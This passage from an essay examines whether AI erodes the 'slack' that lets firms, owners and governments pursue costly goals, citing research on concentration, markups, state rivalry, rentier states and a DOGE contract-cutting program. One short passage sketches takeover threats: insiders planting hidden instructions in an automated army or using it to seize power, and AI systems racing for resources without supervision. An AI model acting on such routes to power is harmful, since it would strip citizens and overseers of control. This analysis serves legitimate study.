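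Petrol stations post their prices on large signs, so a pricing algorithm can easily track them. In the repair company's business, firms submit sealed bids for contracts every few years, so an algorithm has little to track. Slack from pricing algorithms is therefore likely to be greatest where prices are public and change often.

### Who can afford AI

The fixed cost of installing AI could also protect large firms, because a company with a million customers can spread it over more sales than one with a thousand. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) include this effect in a model of a whole economy in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco released the paper in August, but they label it an incomplete draft, so its numbers may change.

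Each firm in the model makes its own version of a product, and some firms are more productive than others. Buyers react less to the prices of larger firms, which therefore charge higher markups:

markup = e / (e − 1), where e = 7.21 × q^(−0.24)

Here e is the percentage of its sales that a firm loses when it raises its price by 1 per cent, and q is its output relative to a typical firm's. A typical firm charges 16 per cent more than the cost of producing another unit. This markup is 20 per cent for a firm twice its size and 13 per cent for a firm half its size.

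In Firooz and colleagues' model, firms can pay a fixed cost to use AI, which together with skilled staff can replace some of their other workers. The most productive firms adopt first. The model measures concentration by the share of sales that goes to the largest tenth of firms. When AI becomes cheaper, existing users, who are mostly large, cut their costs and gain customers, so concentration rises. But smaller firms also start to adopt AI and win customers back. This second effect becomes the stronger one as adoption spreads, and concentration peaks when about 15 per cent of firms have adopted. In a US Census Bureau survey, adoption was about 18 per cent between November 2025 and January 2026, so Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall from here.

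The prediction is fragile, since a difference of three points is about the size of the model's error. When Firooz and colleagues fitted the model to American data, it put adoption at 15.2 per cent, so the economy in the model is roughly at the peak. Other surveys, which count adoption differently, put it near 70 per cent. The model also fixes the number of firms making goods, and none of them can fail. "Entry" means that an existing firm starts to use AI, so the model can't show whether many new start-ups would lower prices or whether a firm with a costly goal would survive.

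Data could give large firms a further advantage, because every firm in the model produces data as a by-product of making things, and large firms produce more of it. Firooz and colleagues tried a version in which firms use their own data to improve their AI, and concentration still rose and then fell. They also cite Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, who found that cheaper computing, for instance after Amazon began renting out its servers, favored large firms with a lot of data, while better tools for processing raw data, including modern language models, helped smaller firms that had used less AI. So the effect on competition depends on the kind of AI progress as well as the amount.

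### What has happened to concentration and markups

Early evidence linked AI to greater industry concentration. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, studied listed American companies from 2010 to 2018. Large firms were more likely to invest in AI and grew more when they did, and industries that hired more AI workers became more concentrated.

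Firooz and colleagues repeated the analysis with job advertisements and extended it to 2025. They measure AI adoption as the share of a firm's advertisements that ask for AI skills, which rose nationally from about 0.5 per cent in 2010 to over 2.5 per cent in 2025. They tested whether concentration and markups rose faster in industries where this share grew more. The table shows the extra change associated with a one standard deviation larger rise in the share.

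| Measure | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of industry sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
| Concentration index (sum of squared market shares) | +30% | +0.6% |
| Average markup | +5% | +4% |

The link with concentration disappeared after 2019, since neither later figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The link with markups remained, although the figure for the earlier period is only weakly significant.

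These are correlations across fewer than 90 industries, and causation could run the other way if firms with rising markups have more money to hire AI specialists. The measure also misses small firms that buy a chatbot subscription without hiring AI specialists, which is probably how most small firms adopt AI now. The sample contains only listed companies, so sales lost to private start-ups don't show up in it. Competition may therefore have increased more than the table suggests.

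Still, the results fit poorly with premise 5. Markups in the industries that adopted AI most rose relative to other industries. They should have fallen if AI were already pushing prices down by more than it lowered costs.

Concentration and markups can move in opposite directions because concentration depends on how sales are divided among firms, while the markup depends on how far the price is above the cost of another unit. If every firm's cost of another unit falls from 80 to 60 and the price falls from 100 to 80, the markup ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.33, even if small firms are taking sales from large ones.

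In Firooz and colleagues' model, AI's effect on markups depends on why AI spreads. If AI becomes cheaper, the firms that use it have lower costs and keep part of the saving, so the average markup keeps rising. If AI becomes easier to install, existing users' costs hardly change, and the average markup eventually falls as smaller firms with lower markups gain customers. Because the link between AI and markups has stayed positive, they infer that AI has spread so far mainly because it became cheaper.

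AI pricing software may also raise markups. Adams and colleagues (2026) found that large firms are more likely to adopt it, and that adopters grow faster and charge higher markups, especially if they are large. The software might raise markups by helping firms collude or by showing them which customers will pay more. The link could also run the other way, with firms that already have pricing power being more likely to buy the software.

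### From markups to slack

A higher markup doesn't guarantee more slack, because firms have to pay for the AI. Firooz and colleagues calculate markups from sales and the cost of goods sold, an accounting figure that usually leaves out software development and other overheads. In this example, AI raises the markup but reduces slack:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 84 |
| Cost of another unit | 80 | 60 |
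| Markup (price / cost) | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| Fixed cost of AI, per unit | 0 | 10 |
| Return that investors require | 6 | 6 |
| Slack | 14 | 8 |

If the 10 is a payment to an AI supplier, the supplier has taken the place of the landowner who charged the mining company a royalty, and it decides what to do with the money. Chatterji and colleagues describe a firm caught between a few powerful AI suppliers, who raise its costs, and well-informed customers, who push down its price. Such a firm could lose slack even if markup data made its industry look comfortable.

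The average also hides differences between firms. Firooz and colleagues weight markups by sales, so the largest AI users count the most. In their model, when a typical firm's output halves because it avoids AI, its markup falls from 16 to 13 per cent while the average rises. Rising average markups therefore won't help a company that avoids AI to keep people employed.

Slack may therefore now be moving between firms. Large AI users seem to be keeping some of their savings, which gives their managers and owners more choice. Smaller firms that use little AI may already face the harder competition that premise 5 describes, though these data can't confirm it.

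### Whether firms become more alike

In the earlier failure-rate examples, greater similarity between firms seemed to threaten costly goals only if prices also fell towards average cost. The markup data show little sign of such a fall among large firms, and it is unclear whether AI is making firms more alike.

In the model from Firooz and colleagues, only firms above a certain level of productivity find AI worth its fixed cost, so it first helps those already ahead. Suppose a leading firm has costs of 90, a lagging one has costs of 100, and AI cuts costs by a fifth. When the leader adopts AI, its costs fall to 72 and the gap grows from 10 to 28 per cent of the laggard's costs. When the laggard also adopts it, its costs fall to 80 and the gap returns to 10 per cent. If firms can also improve AI with their own data, larger firms keep an extra advantage and the gap stays wider.

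The data so far fit the early stage. Firms that later adopted AI were already larger in 2010, and firms that increased AI hiring the most between 2010 and 2025 also tended to grow the most. But the link that Kazakis found between AI and efficiency at companies with low markups was, if anything, stronger among those that already employed AI specialists at the start of his sample. If that is right, AI may be helping firms under pressure catch up with comfortable ones.

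The effect could also depend on the type of AI. Chatterji and colleagues describe a model by Ide and Talamàs in which AI that only assists people helps less knowledgeable workers most, while AI that can complete work on its own favors the most knowledgeable. The model covers workers, but a similar pattern seems plausible for firms. A chatbot that drafts contracts brings a badly run firm closer to a well-run one, whereas a system that carries out whole projects may be worth more to a firm that knows which projects to choose.

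While adoption is uneven, a firm that adopts AI early can more easily afford a costly goal. If the leading firm's costs are 72 a unit and it spends another 3 on its plant in the town, its total is 75, and a competitor at 100 is no threat to it. Once the competitor's costs fall to 80, the spending on the plant takes up more than a third of the leader's remaining advantage of 8.

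## Where governments get room for choice, and what AI changes

A government that gets ahead of other countries in AI might gain room for choice in the same way as a company that adopts it early. But the argument about slack fits firms better than states. Firms can lose customers to better-run competitors, but few people emigrate just because a neighbouring country is better run. A government also depends on its own people more than a company does, since it needs them to fund it, staff it and mostly obey it.

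A government's slack in competition with other states consists of a security margin and fiscal room. The security margin is how much weaker the country could become before a rival could conquer or coerce it. Fiscal room is the money the government can raise beyond what it must spend to survive, which includes defence, interest on its debts and whatever keeps the army and police loyal. A country with an ocean on each side and a good credit rating has plenty of both, so it can pay for opera houses, foreign aid or early retirement without endangering itself.

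Officials' latitude is the freedom of soldiers, police officers, tax inspectors and judges to interpret an order, delay it or refuse it. This is slack too, but it belongs to the officials, like the half hour a day that the repairers spent on things nobody ordered. It usually leaves the government with less choice. For example, a president who wants to clear a square of protesters has to find police who will do it. Citizens also limit the government's choices when they strike, march or hide income from the tax office.

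So a government can have a lot of room against rival states and little against its own people, or the reverse. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has managed without one since, but its governments have to win elections and obey the courts. North Korea's government can do almost anything to its citizens, yet it spends an unusually large share of the country's small income on weapons.

### Selection among states

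The political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from one another, just as nobody guarantees a firm's survival in a market, so each has to look after itself. States that do this badly suffer, and others copy those that do well. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, for example, armies around the world copied the Prussian general staff.

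*Institutional selection in international relations* (Spruyt, 1994) argues that sovereign territorial states had advantages over forms of political organization that lost out, such as the leagues of trading towns that once dominated the Baltic. Territorial rulers standardized weights and measures, which made their economies more rational, and this went along with a greater capacity to wage war.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, argued in 2015 that military and economic competition limits what societies can do with technology. Critics of technological determinism say that a technology only opens a door. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Dafoe replied that competition pushes people through it. A group can ignore a useful invention as long as all the others do. Once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others have to adopt it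 or lose their resources to that group.

If this is right, technology also affects which kinds of government last. In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe consider technologies that favour less egalitarian states. If such a technology gives a dictatorship more power than it gives a democracy, competition will favour the dictatorship, whatever the people of either country want. This seems to have been normal for much of history. Some small Greek states were fairly democratic for a couple of centuries, but such states tended to lose their democratic features as they expanded or fell under the influence of larger ones. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, likewise treats modern democracy as the product of unusual conditions that may not last.

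But states rarely cease to exist. Waltz acknowledged this when he asked which were more likely to be around in a hundred years, countries including the Soviet Union and Uganda or companies including Ford and IBM, and bet on the countries. The Soviet Union broke up twelve years later, though nobody had conquered it.

J. C. Sharman (2015) questioned whether selection among states works at all. If competition removed weak states, the smallest should have gone first, but many have survived for a very long time. Liechtenstein, for example, has survived without an army since 1868. Tanisha Fazal found that many states have died since 1816, especially those caught between two powerful rivals. About half the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist. But violent state death has been very rare since 1945, which Fazal attributes largely to a norm against conquest. Even losing half the countries in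 about two centuries is slow compared with business, where roughly half of new American firms close within about five years.

These objections are strong against the idea that competition eliminates states with costly goals, but weaker against Dafoe's argument, because a state can lose territory, trade or influence without disappearing, and a government can fall while its country survives. Micro-states may also be a special case. Liechtenstein is safe because its neighbours are peaceful and would be embarrassed to invade it, so it depends on a security margin that other countries provide.

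Larger countries have relied on allies for security in the same way. The 2016 conference paper *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* examines how states with strong allies responded to military pressure after 1945. Democracies lowered taxes at first and shifted public spending towards social programmes, then in the long run raised taxes under a new bargain with their citizens. Autocracies raised taxes immediately and took as much wealth as they could, without building lasting fiscal institutions. Protection seems to have given both kinds of government room for choice, and who ran the government determined how that room was used, as with the family and the fund that could each have owned the repair company.

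A firm's slack often comes from its rivals' inefficiency. A state's security margin comes more from geography, allies and other governments' respect for borders, which wouldn't disappear if every civil service became more efficient. The danger from AI is narrower. If it gave one country a new weapon, other states' margins would shrink even if their governments were no more efficient than before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states seek relative power because they can't count on help from others, and that AI could transform both the economic and the military foundations of that power, perhaps enough for one state to dominate its rivals.

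### Fear of falling behind

Governments may also give up costly goals out of fear, long before anyone attacks them. The best evidence comes from Milner and Solstad, who asked in *Technological Change and the International System* why, in some periods, many countries adopted many new technologies at once. New technology usually hurts somebody, such as canal owners when railways arrive, and those people lobby the government to block it. Milner and Solstad argue that governments give in to them more readily when the world feels safe.

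In the model, a government chooses how much to support a new technology. Established firms reward it for limiting support, while consumers reward it for giving more. The government may then get into a dispute with another country. If one side is much stronger, the weaker one backs down. If they are close in strength, both escalate and either could win. Technology makes a country stronger, so supporting it improves the government's chances in a dispute.

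Technology helps a government more when countries are closely matched in power. Suppose a country is equally likely to face any rival from 10 points weaker than average to 10 points stronger. One extra point of strength moves it past 5 per cent of its possible rivals. If rivals range only from 5 points weaker to 5 points stronger, the same point moves it past 10 per cent. Even the canal owners become less hostile to railways when countries are closely matched, since they would also lose from a national defeat.

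To test this, Milner and Solstad tracked the use of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured the concentration of power from each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. When concentration fell one standard deviation below its average, the use of new technologies per person grew by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26 per cent. At those rates, use doubles in about 12 years instead of 16.

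Changes in concentration also tended to come before changes in adoption, as one would expect if governments were responding to the danger. In a case study, Milner and Solstad found that policymakers came to support Sweden's first railways because of growing international competition.

The more than 80,000 observations cover only 188 years, and the global concentration of power changed greatly only a few times in that period. The largest jumps followed major wars, which also changed many other things. The measure of power also overlaps with the outcome it is supposed to explain, because a country that electrifies uses more energy and so counts as more powerful. Milner and Solstad's results held when they used measures based only on military strength and population.

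The finding is the closest thing the AI argument has to evidence that slack has let states pursue goals that put them at a disadvantage. Protecting canal owners made a country weaker, and governments did more of it when they had room to. This changed without any state having to be destroyed. But the data cover only support for technology, so they can't show whether governments that felt threatened also gave up pensions or civil liberties.

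Countries adopted technology faster as they became more democratic, which is some evidence against the worry about less egalitarian states. Perhaps they did so because telephones and tractors were useful only if many ordinary people bought and operated them, which may not be true of AI.

The finding also doesn't imply that AI will put every government under more pressure. Milner and Solstad point out that when a few countries are far ahead, the rest have less reason to spend money trying to catch up. If two countries ended up with nearly all the advanced AI, many others might choose not to compete and instead protect the businesses it threatens, at least until one of the two made demands on them.

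### Officials who can refuse

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power in Moscow. They had tanks and controlled the television stations, but they also needed a few hundred people to follow orders. They told an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but the unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even dictatorships are among the institutions that can't function without people. A government can't harm the population too badly when its soldiers and police come from that population, because those soldiers and police may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. In ordinary administration, officials apply the law with some judgment, so a harsh rule may turn out less harsh in practice.

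AI could remove much of this friction. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to want AI partly because it is cheaper and more consistent than human staff, and partly because AI systems, if the government can control them, don't take bribes, build rival power bases or object on grounds of conscience. Better surveillance might also let a government stop protests before they grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case of a dictator whose automated army and police force are completely loyal.

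Some power to refuse would remain, because people have to build and maintain the machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that insiders could plant hidden instructions, that people at the companies building an automated army could use it to take power, and that foreign hackers could seize control of it. A ruler might have to worry about fifty engineers instead of 50,000 police officers. Citizens would be worse off, since the officers have relatives in every town and the engineers may not.

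Officials have used their discretion to do harm as well as good. County registrars in the American South had wide discretion over who passed a literacy test, and for decades they used it to stop black citizens from voting. Software that applied the same test to everybody would have been an improvement. Removing discretion can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the officials or the people above them are more dangerous, and that can change after an election.

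Citizens could also use AI to create friction for governments, as workers did for employers when they adopted it first. Someone who would never have challenged a refused benefit claim can now have software write the appeal in a few minutes. If enough people appeal, the benefits office slows down, and its managers may have to settle claims they would once have won by default.

### A government funded by AI

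Governments also depend on their people for money. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers made their institutions more responsive because they needed their subjects' taxes and military service. A country that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a willing mass army has a reason to extend the vote. In this account, rivalry between states helped citizens because foreign threats left rulers less room for choice and forced them to bargain with people at home.

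They compare a government without this tie to a rentier state, a country that lives mainly on outside income, such as oil revenue, and taxes its citizens only lightly. Such a government doesn't need a productive population in the same way, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. If AI does most of the work, governments could live on its owners' profits as rentier states live on oil revenue.

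A government's room for choice against its rivals depends on what those rivals do with AI. Suppose a government collects 300 a year, 240 of it from taxes on ordinary people's wages and spending. It must spend 100 to keep the country running and 80 to deter its main rival, which leaves 120 to use as it chooses. If half the taxpayers stopped paying, it would lose all 120.

AI then raises the government's revenue to 600, but only 100 comes from ordinary people and the rest from AI companies. The cost of running the country stays at 100.

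| Situation | Revenue | Defence needed | Left to choose with | Left if half the citizens stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 300 | 80 | 120 | 0 |
| Rival gets nothing from AI | 600 | 80 | 420 | 370 |
| Rival arms at the same pace | 600 | 380 | 120 | 70 |
| Rival arms faster | 600 | 430 | 70 | 20 |

In all three cases with AI, the government could survive a tax strike more comfortably than before, so it has gained room against its citizens. It has gained room against its rival in the first case, kept the same amount in the second and lost some in the third. The second case is Frank's arms race, in which the whole gain goes to weapons. The third is probably the worst for ordinary people, because less money remains for anything except defence and people have less power to insist on a share of it.

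Citizens could get some of that power back if the pressure became extreme. If defence cost 480, the government would have only 20 to spare, and a tax strike costing 50 would matter again. The government might then have to bargain, as Tilly's rulers did, if it relied on human tax inspectors and police, but automated ones might let it force people to pay.

If a country has no AI companies of its own, and wages fall while the profits go abroad, its government's revenue drops from 300 to 160, less than the 180 it must spend. The government would have less room for choice against rivals, and it might come to depend on lenders or a foreign AI supplier instead of its citizens. The rentier analogy therefore fits best in countries that have the AI profits and can tax them.

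The analogy has other weaknesses. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found in 2011 that growing reliance on natural resources did not generally push them towards dictatorship. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it became rich from oil, and it kept them. Oil also leaves most of the population doing ordinary jobs that somebody needs done. AI might not, which would make it a more severe case than oil, but nobody has observed such a case.

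Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a tail risk, unlikely but very serious, in which AI that matches people at most mental work radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. Carvalho thinks AI could also create abundance and an unprecedented degree of freedom.

Winning a race against other states might not protect citizens either. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) criticizes the view that the United States should race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, in order to defend liberal democracy against China. If such a system gave its owner a decisive military advantage over other states, it would also change the balance of power at home. In the example, the government with 420 to spend is the safest from its rival and has the least reason to listen to its taxpayers. It may still listen, because it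 has to win elections or because its leaders want to, but citizens' influence would depend more on those reasons and less on the government's need for their taxes.

### Cutting contracts at Veterans Affairs

A small American case from 2025 shows how a government can use AI to cut its own spending without foreign pressure. The Trump administration had set up a cost-cutting team called the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). In June 2025, the news organization ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer had written a program that used AI to find contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans.

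The program gave the AI model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and asked whether the department could do without that contract. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer told ProPublica that mistakes had been made and that he would never recommend simply acting on the code's output.

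ProPublica found that the department had already cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. One paid to maintain a gene-sequencing machine that researchers used to develop better cancer treatments. Another paid for blood sample analysis for a research project, and a third provided tools to measure and improve nursing care. The department said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in all, but it isn't clear how much the AI's judgments influenced those decisions.

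Research and better future care suffered, and both are easy to mistake for overhead because no patient is present. Some of the flagged contracts may well have been wasteful. But Stigler's warning about waste applies, because the program couldn't identify a contract's purpose if the explanation came after the first few pages, and its instructions reflected someone's view of what the department was supposed to do.

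AI's main contribution here was speed. Without AI, a small team of outsiders who wanted to cut thousands of contracts would have needed officials who knew the work to read them, and those officials could have argued, delayed or explained what the gene sequencer did. The department's staff still had a part in the final decisions, so they kept some room for choice, but the program let the team produce a list before consulting most of them.

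The United States had the largest military budget in the world and could borrow easily, so it had enough slack to afford the gene sequencer despite competition from rival states. The administration had different priorities from the people who had signed the contract, and AI made it easier to act on those priorities.

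## Sources of discretion that do not depend on inefficiency

The wealth and safety that let the United States fund the gene sequencer would remain if its civil service became leaner. Firms and their owners may also have discretion that doesn't depend on waste. According to Premise 3, much of the slack in the economy came from friction and human inefficiency. If a good deal of it came from other sources, people could still pursue goals that require some sacrifice even after AI removed all the waste.

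### Owners who pay for it themselves

An owner can pay for a goal by accepting a lower return, as the family firm in the earlier example does. In Gary Becker's theory of prejudice, which fits the evidence from bank deregulation, discriminating employers also accept lower returns. Becker's *Discrimination, Economic*, an encyclopedia article from the 1960s, measures the strength of a prejudice by the income a person will give up to satisfy it. By the same measure, the strength of an owner's loyalty to a town is the profit the owner gives up to keep a plant there.

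How much prejudice costs an employer depends on the other employers. Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, 50 of whom belong to a disliked group, and unprejudiced employers have 200 jobs to fill. All 50 can work for unprejudiced employers at the full wage, so a prejudiced employer loses nothing by refusing to hire them. If the group grows to 300, at least 100 of its members need jobs with prejudiced employers, who will hire them only at a discount. An employer who still refuses then pays more for labor than competitors who hire them. Becker also noted that if a union or an equal-pay law keeps the group's wages from falling, refusing to hire them again costs nothing, and he expected more employers to refuse.

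*Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black 1999) explains that Becker's theory implies competition should drive discriminating employers out of the market in the long run. Becker himself was more cautious and thought competition would greatly reduce discrimination without ending it, according to Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker saw the scourge of discrimination*. This is roughly what happened in the states that deregulated their banks.

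The usual objection to relying on generous owners is that their share of the economy shrinks because other owners reinvest more. Suppose two owners each have 100 million dollars and spend 2 per cent of their fortune a year on themselves. One earns 6 per cent a year, and the other earns 4 per cent because of the plant in the town. After 50 years they have about 711 million and 269 million, so the second owner's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to a little over a quarter.

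A patient owner can make up for the lower return from pursuing other goals by spending less on themselves, as in Blume and Easley's model. An owner who keeps a less profitable plant open instead of buying a yacht can keep up with a rival who buys one. This works only while the goal costs no more than rivals spend on themselves, and goals that AI doesn't make cheaper will take a larger share of the return as everything else gets cheaper. The owner's heirs may also prefer to spend the money on themselves.

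Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should make as much money as possible for shareholders within the rules of society. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept that executives work for the shareholders but point out that shareholders also buy fair trade coffee and free-range chicken. They ask why someone who would spend 100 dollars to prevent 120 dollars' worth of pollution wouldn't want a company he partly owns to do the same.

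Friedman argued that the company should make the money and the shareholders can give it away. Hart and Zingales agree about charity but not about cases where the same act produces both the profit and the harm. Their example is Walmart's sale of the high-capacity magazines that killers use in mass shootings. Shareholders who spend their dividends on gun control may achieve much less than the company could by not selling the magazines.

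In their model, a company chooses between a clean method and a dirty one that earns more but harms outsiders. A shareholder votes for the clean method if

λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / damage

where λ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the shareholder gives to harm done to others. Suppose the dirty method earns 110, the clean one earns 100, and the damage is 40. Anyone with a λ above 0.25 votes for clean. If the damage is only 10, the company would be giving up 10 to do 10 worth of good, which is the same as making a donation, and nobody votes for it. So even generous shareholders should want companies to leave ordinary donations to them, which casts doubt on some of the giving that Cheng and colleagues studied.

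Ed Stack, the chief executive of the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods, stopped selling assault-style rifles in 2018 after a school shooting in Florida. In his slides, Zingales (2019) quotes him saying "I don't really care what the financial implication is". Stack controlled most of the company's votes, so nobody could easily overrule him.

Where no one has that kind of control, a takeover can undo the choice. Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders feel responsible only for decisions they take part in, so they will pay full price for shares in a company that is already dirty. A buyer can therefore offer slightly more than 100 for the clean company, switch it to the dirty method, and own a company worth 110. No small shareholder's sale decides the outcome, so few feel they have chosen it. The reverse takeover would lose money, because the buyer would pay 110 for a dirty company and turn it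 into a clean one worth 100.

A clean company that avoids a takeover will still find it hard to grow. Whoever owns the shares when the policy changes bears the fall in price from 110 to 100, and later buyers pay the lower price and earn a normal return. But suppose a new plant costs 100 and has to earn 10 a year to satisfy investors. If a dirty plant earns 10 and a clean one earns 9, outside investors who care only about the return won't fund the clean one. The existing owners would have to fund it at a loss, and do so again whenever a plant wears out. Owners' preferences can therefore protect what a company already does much more easily than they can help it expand.

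AI companies have owners and founders who say they care about more than profit. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, an IMF working paper, worked out how such a company should set its prices. (Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) A monopolist that wants only profit follows the rule behind the markups in Firooz and colleagues' model, where ε is the strength of buyers' response to the price:

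(price − cost) / price = 1 / ε

Lehr and Restrepo sum up a firm's motives in a number, M. At M = 1 the firm maximizes profit, and at M = 0 it sells at cost. A wish to protect workers from sudden losses can raise M, because a higher price slows the spread of AI.

They then imagined a company that owned an AI system able to do the work of one of 525 American occupations at half the cost, and that was willing to give up a dollar of profit to create two dollars of value for the economy. That company would at first charge about 15 per cent above cost, while a profit-maximizer would charge 32 per cent above cost. In the long run, as workers left the occupation, the markups would rise to 20 and 50 per cent. At those prices, the generous company would sell nearly twice as much as the profit-maximizer and earn about 22 per cent less profit. If it also worried about disrupting people's jobs, it would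 initially charge 33 per cent above cost for AI that replaces low-paid workers and 15 per cent for AI that replaces high-paid ones.

This leaves a lot of room for choice, which depends on a markup but not on waste. When Lehr and Restrepo add competing AI suppliers to their model, prices move towards cost whatever the firms' motives. Competition then achieves the goal of a company that wants cheap AI for everyone, but a company that keeps its price up to give cashiers time to retrain loses its customers to cheaper rivals.

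### A richer society

When a firm loses its slack through lower prices, its customers gain what it loses. In the earlier example, the price fell from 100 to 86, so each buyer gained 14 a unit. If the plant in the town adds 3 to the cost of each unit, the firm could charge 89 and explain why. Buyers might be willing to give back 3 of the 14 they gained, so the plant could survive in a market where no firm had any slack.

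Workers can also pay for goals other than profit by accepting lower wages. Nintil points out that some people would rather earn less and work less, so a company that offers only long hours and high pay will eventually run out of recruits. As people get richer, more of them can afford to be choosy about where they work.

Some historical evidence supports this. Workers in today's rich countries worked about 3,000 hours a year in the late nineteenth century and now mostly work well under 2,000. Governments in these countries spent almost nothing on pensions, health care and poor relief in 1900 and now spend about a fifth of national income on them. Charitable giving has grown more slowly. In the United States it has stayed at around 2 per cent of output since 1970, while income per person has more than doubled. Giving the same share of a doubled income pays for twice as many vaccines at the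 same price, but no more hours of nursing if nurses' pay has also doubled.

Robin Hanson, who shares Alexander's view that the present is unusually rich, doubts that the wealth will last. In his 2009 essay *This Is the Dream Time*, he pointed out that if income only doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, while our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Growth in income per person must therefore stop eventually, but population can keep growing until most people live near subsistence, as most did before about 1800. On this view, people today can keep habits and beliefs that don't help them survive because wealth has temporarily grown faster than population.

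Birth rates are an obvious objection, since Nintil notes that they have fallen below two children per woman in advanced economies, but some groups still have many children. The Amish make up roughly 0.1 per cent of Americans and double in number about every 20 years. If they kept that up while the rest of the population stayed the same size, they would be about half the country in 200 years. That is far from certain, because many of their descendants might leave or adopt their neighbors' habits.

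Even 200 years is a long time for a company deciding whether to keep a plant open, so Hanson's argument is urgent only if the number of workers can grow much faster than human families do. That could happen if AI systems do the work and owners can copy them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes replying to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that competition between copies could push the wages of AI systems down to subsistence, meaning the cost of the computers they run on. The income would then go to whoever owned the capital. The workers would be as poor as Hanson expects, but the owners, though there might be very few of them, could be extremely rich and have far more room for choice than any owner has today.

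### Winning now and spending later

An owner who expects to be in that position could put off every costly goal until the competition is over. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a human owner could let AI systems make as much money as possible, without supervision, and decide later how to spend it. In the worst case it describes, the owners wait in a bunker while their AI systems fight above ground, then come out to claim the winnings. An owner who cares about tenants wouldn't fall behind one who cares only about growth, because for now both would be doing the same thing.

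This is the idea behind Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined people controlling 99 per cent of the world's resources and AI systems with other aims controlling 1 per cent. If people divided into 99 equal groups and each copied whatever the AI systems did to gain influence, each group should do as well as the AI systems, so people should end up with 99 per cent of the influence. The assumption is that good aims carry no inherent disadvantage, because people who hold them can copy any strategy that works.

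Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, examined the assumption in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* His standard case is a utilitarian competing with a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. They can behave identically until the last step, when the utilitarian uses the resources to create happiness and the machine uses them to make paper clips. But he thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways.

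Some goals restrict the methods a person can use. Someone who won't lie, or won't cause a great deal of suffering to win, can't copy a rival who will. Others require protecting something in the meantime. Carlsmith's example is frail human bodies, which an opponent with no humans to look after doesn't have to defend. Many of the goals in earlier sections are of this kind. The family that owned the repair company couldn't put off the visits to its tenants for 30 years and make up for it later, because by then the tenants would be dead. A foundation that wants to cure a disease has more scope to wait, although patients would die in the meantime.

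People can also change while they wait. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* mostly expects human owners to keep their share, but also sets out the best case against this view. In that case, people who worry about handing things over to AI start fewer AI companies because they disapprove of them, while those who do take part gradually adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Careful savers then become a shrinking minority without anyone having to defeat them.

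The symmetry also fails when everyone can lose. Suppose two rivals will split a prize of 100 if both hold back, but either could race for all of it, with a 40 per cent chance of ruining them both. A rival who counts ruin as 0 expects 60 from racing, which is more than the 50 from splitting the prize. One who counts ruin as a loss of 100 expects only 20 from racing, and so holds back. The cautious rival knows how to race but doesn't want to. People with a lot to protect will therefore tend to give way to people who mind ruin less.

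The case that worries Carlsmith most is an agent with what he calls locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. In a race to settle the universe, a locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Even a paper-clip maker would refuse to do that, because it wants the galaxy for paper clips. Two paper-clip makers locked in a wasteful race would both prefer to slow down, so they have a reason to make a deal, but a locust has no such reason because it likes the waste. Carlsmith therefore thinks agreements offer real hope for the paper-clip makers but none against the locust, and that *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't separate these situations well enough.

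How much a locust could gain depends on whether territory in space is easier to defend than to attack, which nobody knows. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defense has the advantage at about 80 per cent, and so estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith also notes that competitiveness isn't a single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Intelligence and perhaps consciousness might survive even among locusts because they help in winning. Armstrong makes the same point on a smaller scale about political parties.

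A firm that reinvests every dollar without ever asking why comes fairly close to having locust-like values, though nobody runs a company with those values in the full sense. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition. He finds this frightening because whoever has the power to restrain competition could use it to rule the world or stop it from changing.

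### Slack made by rules

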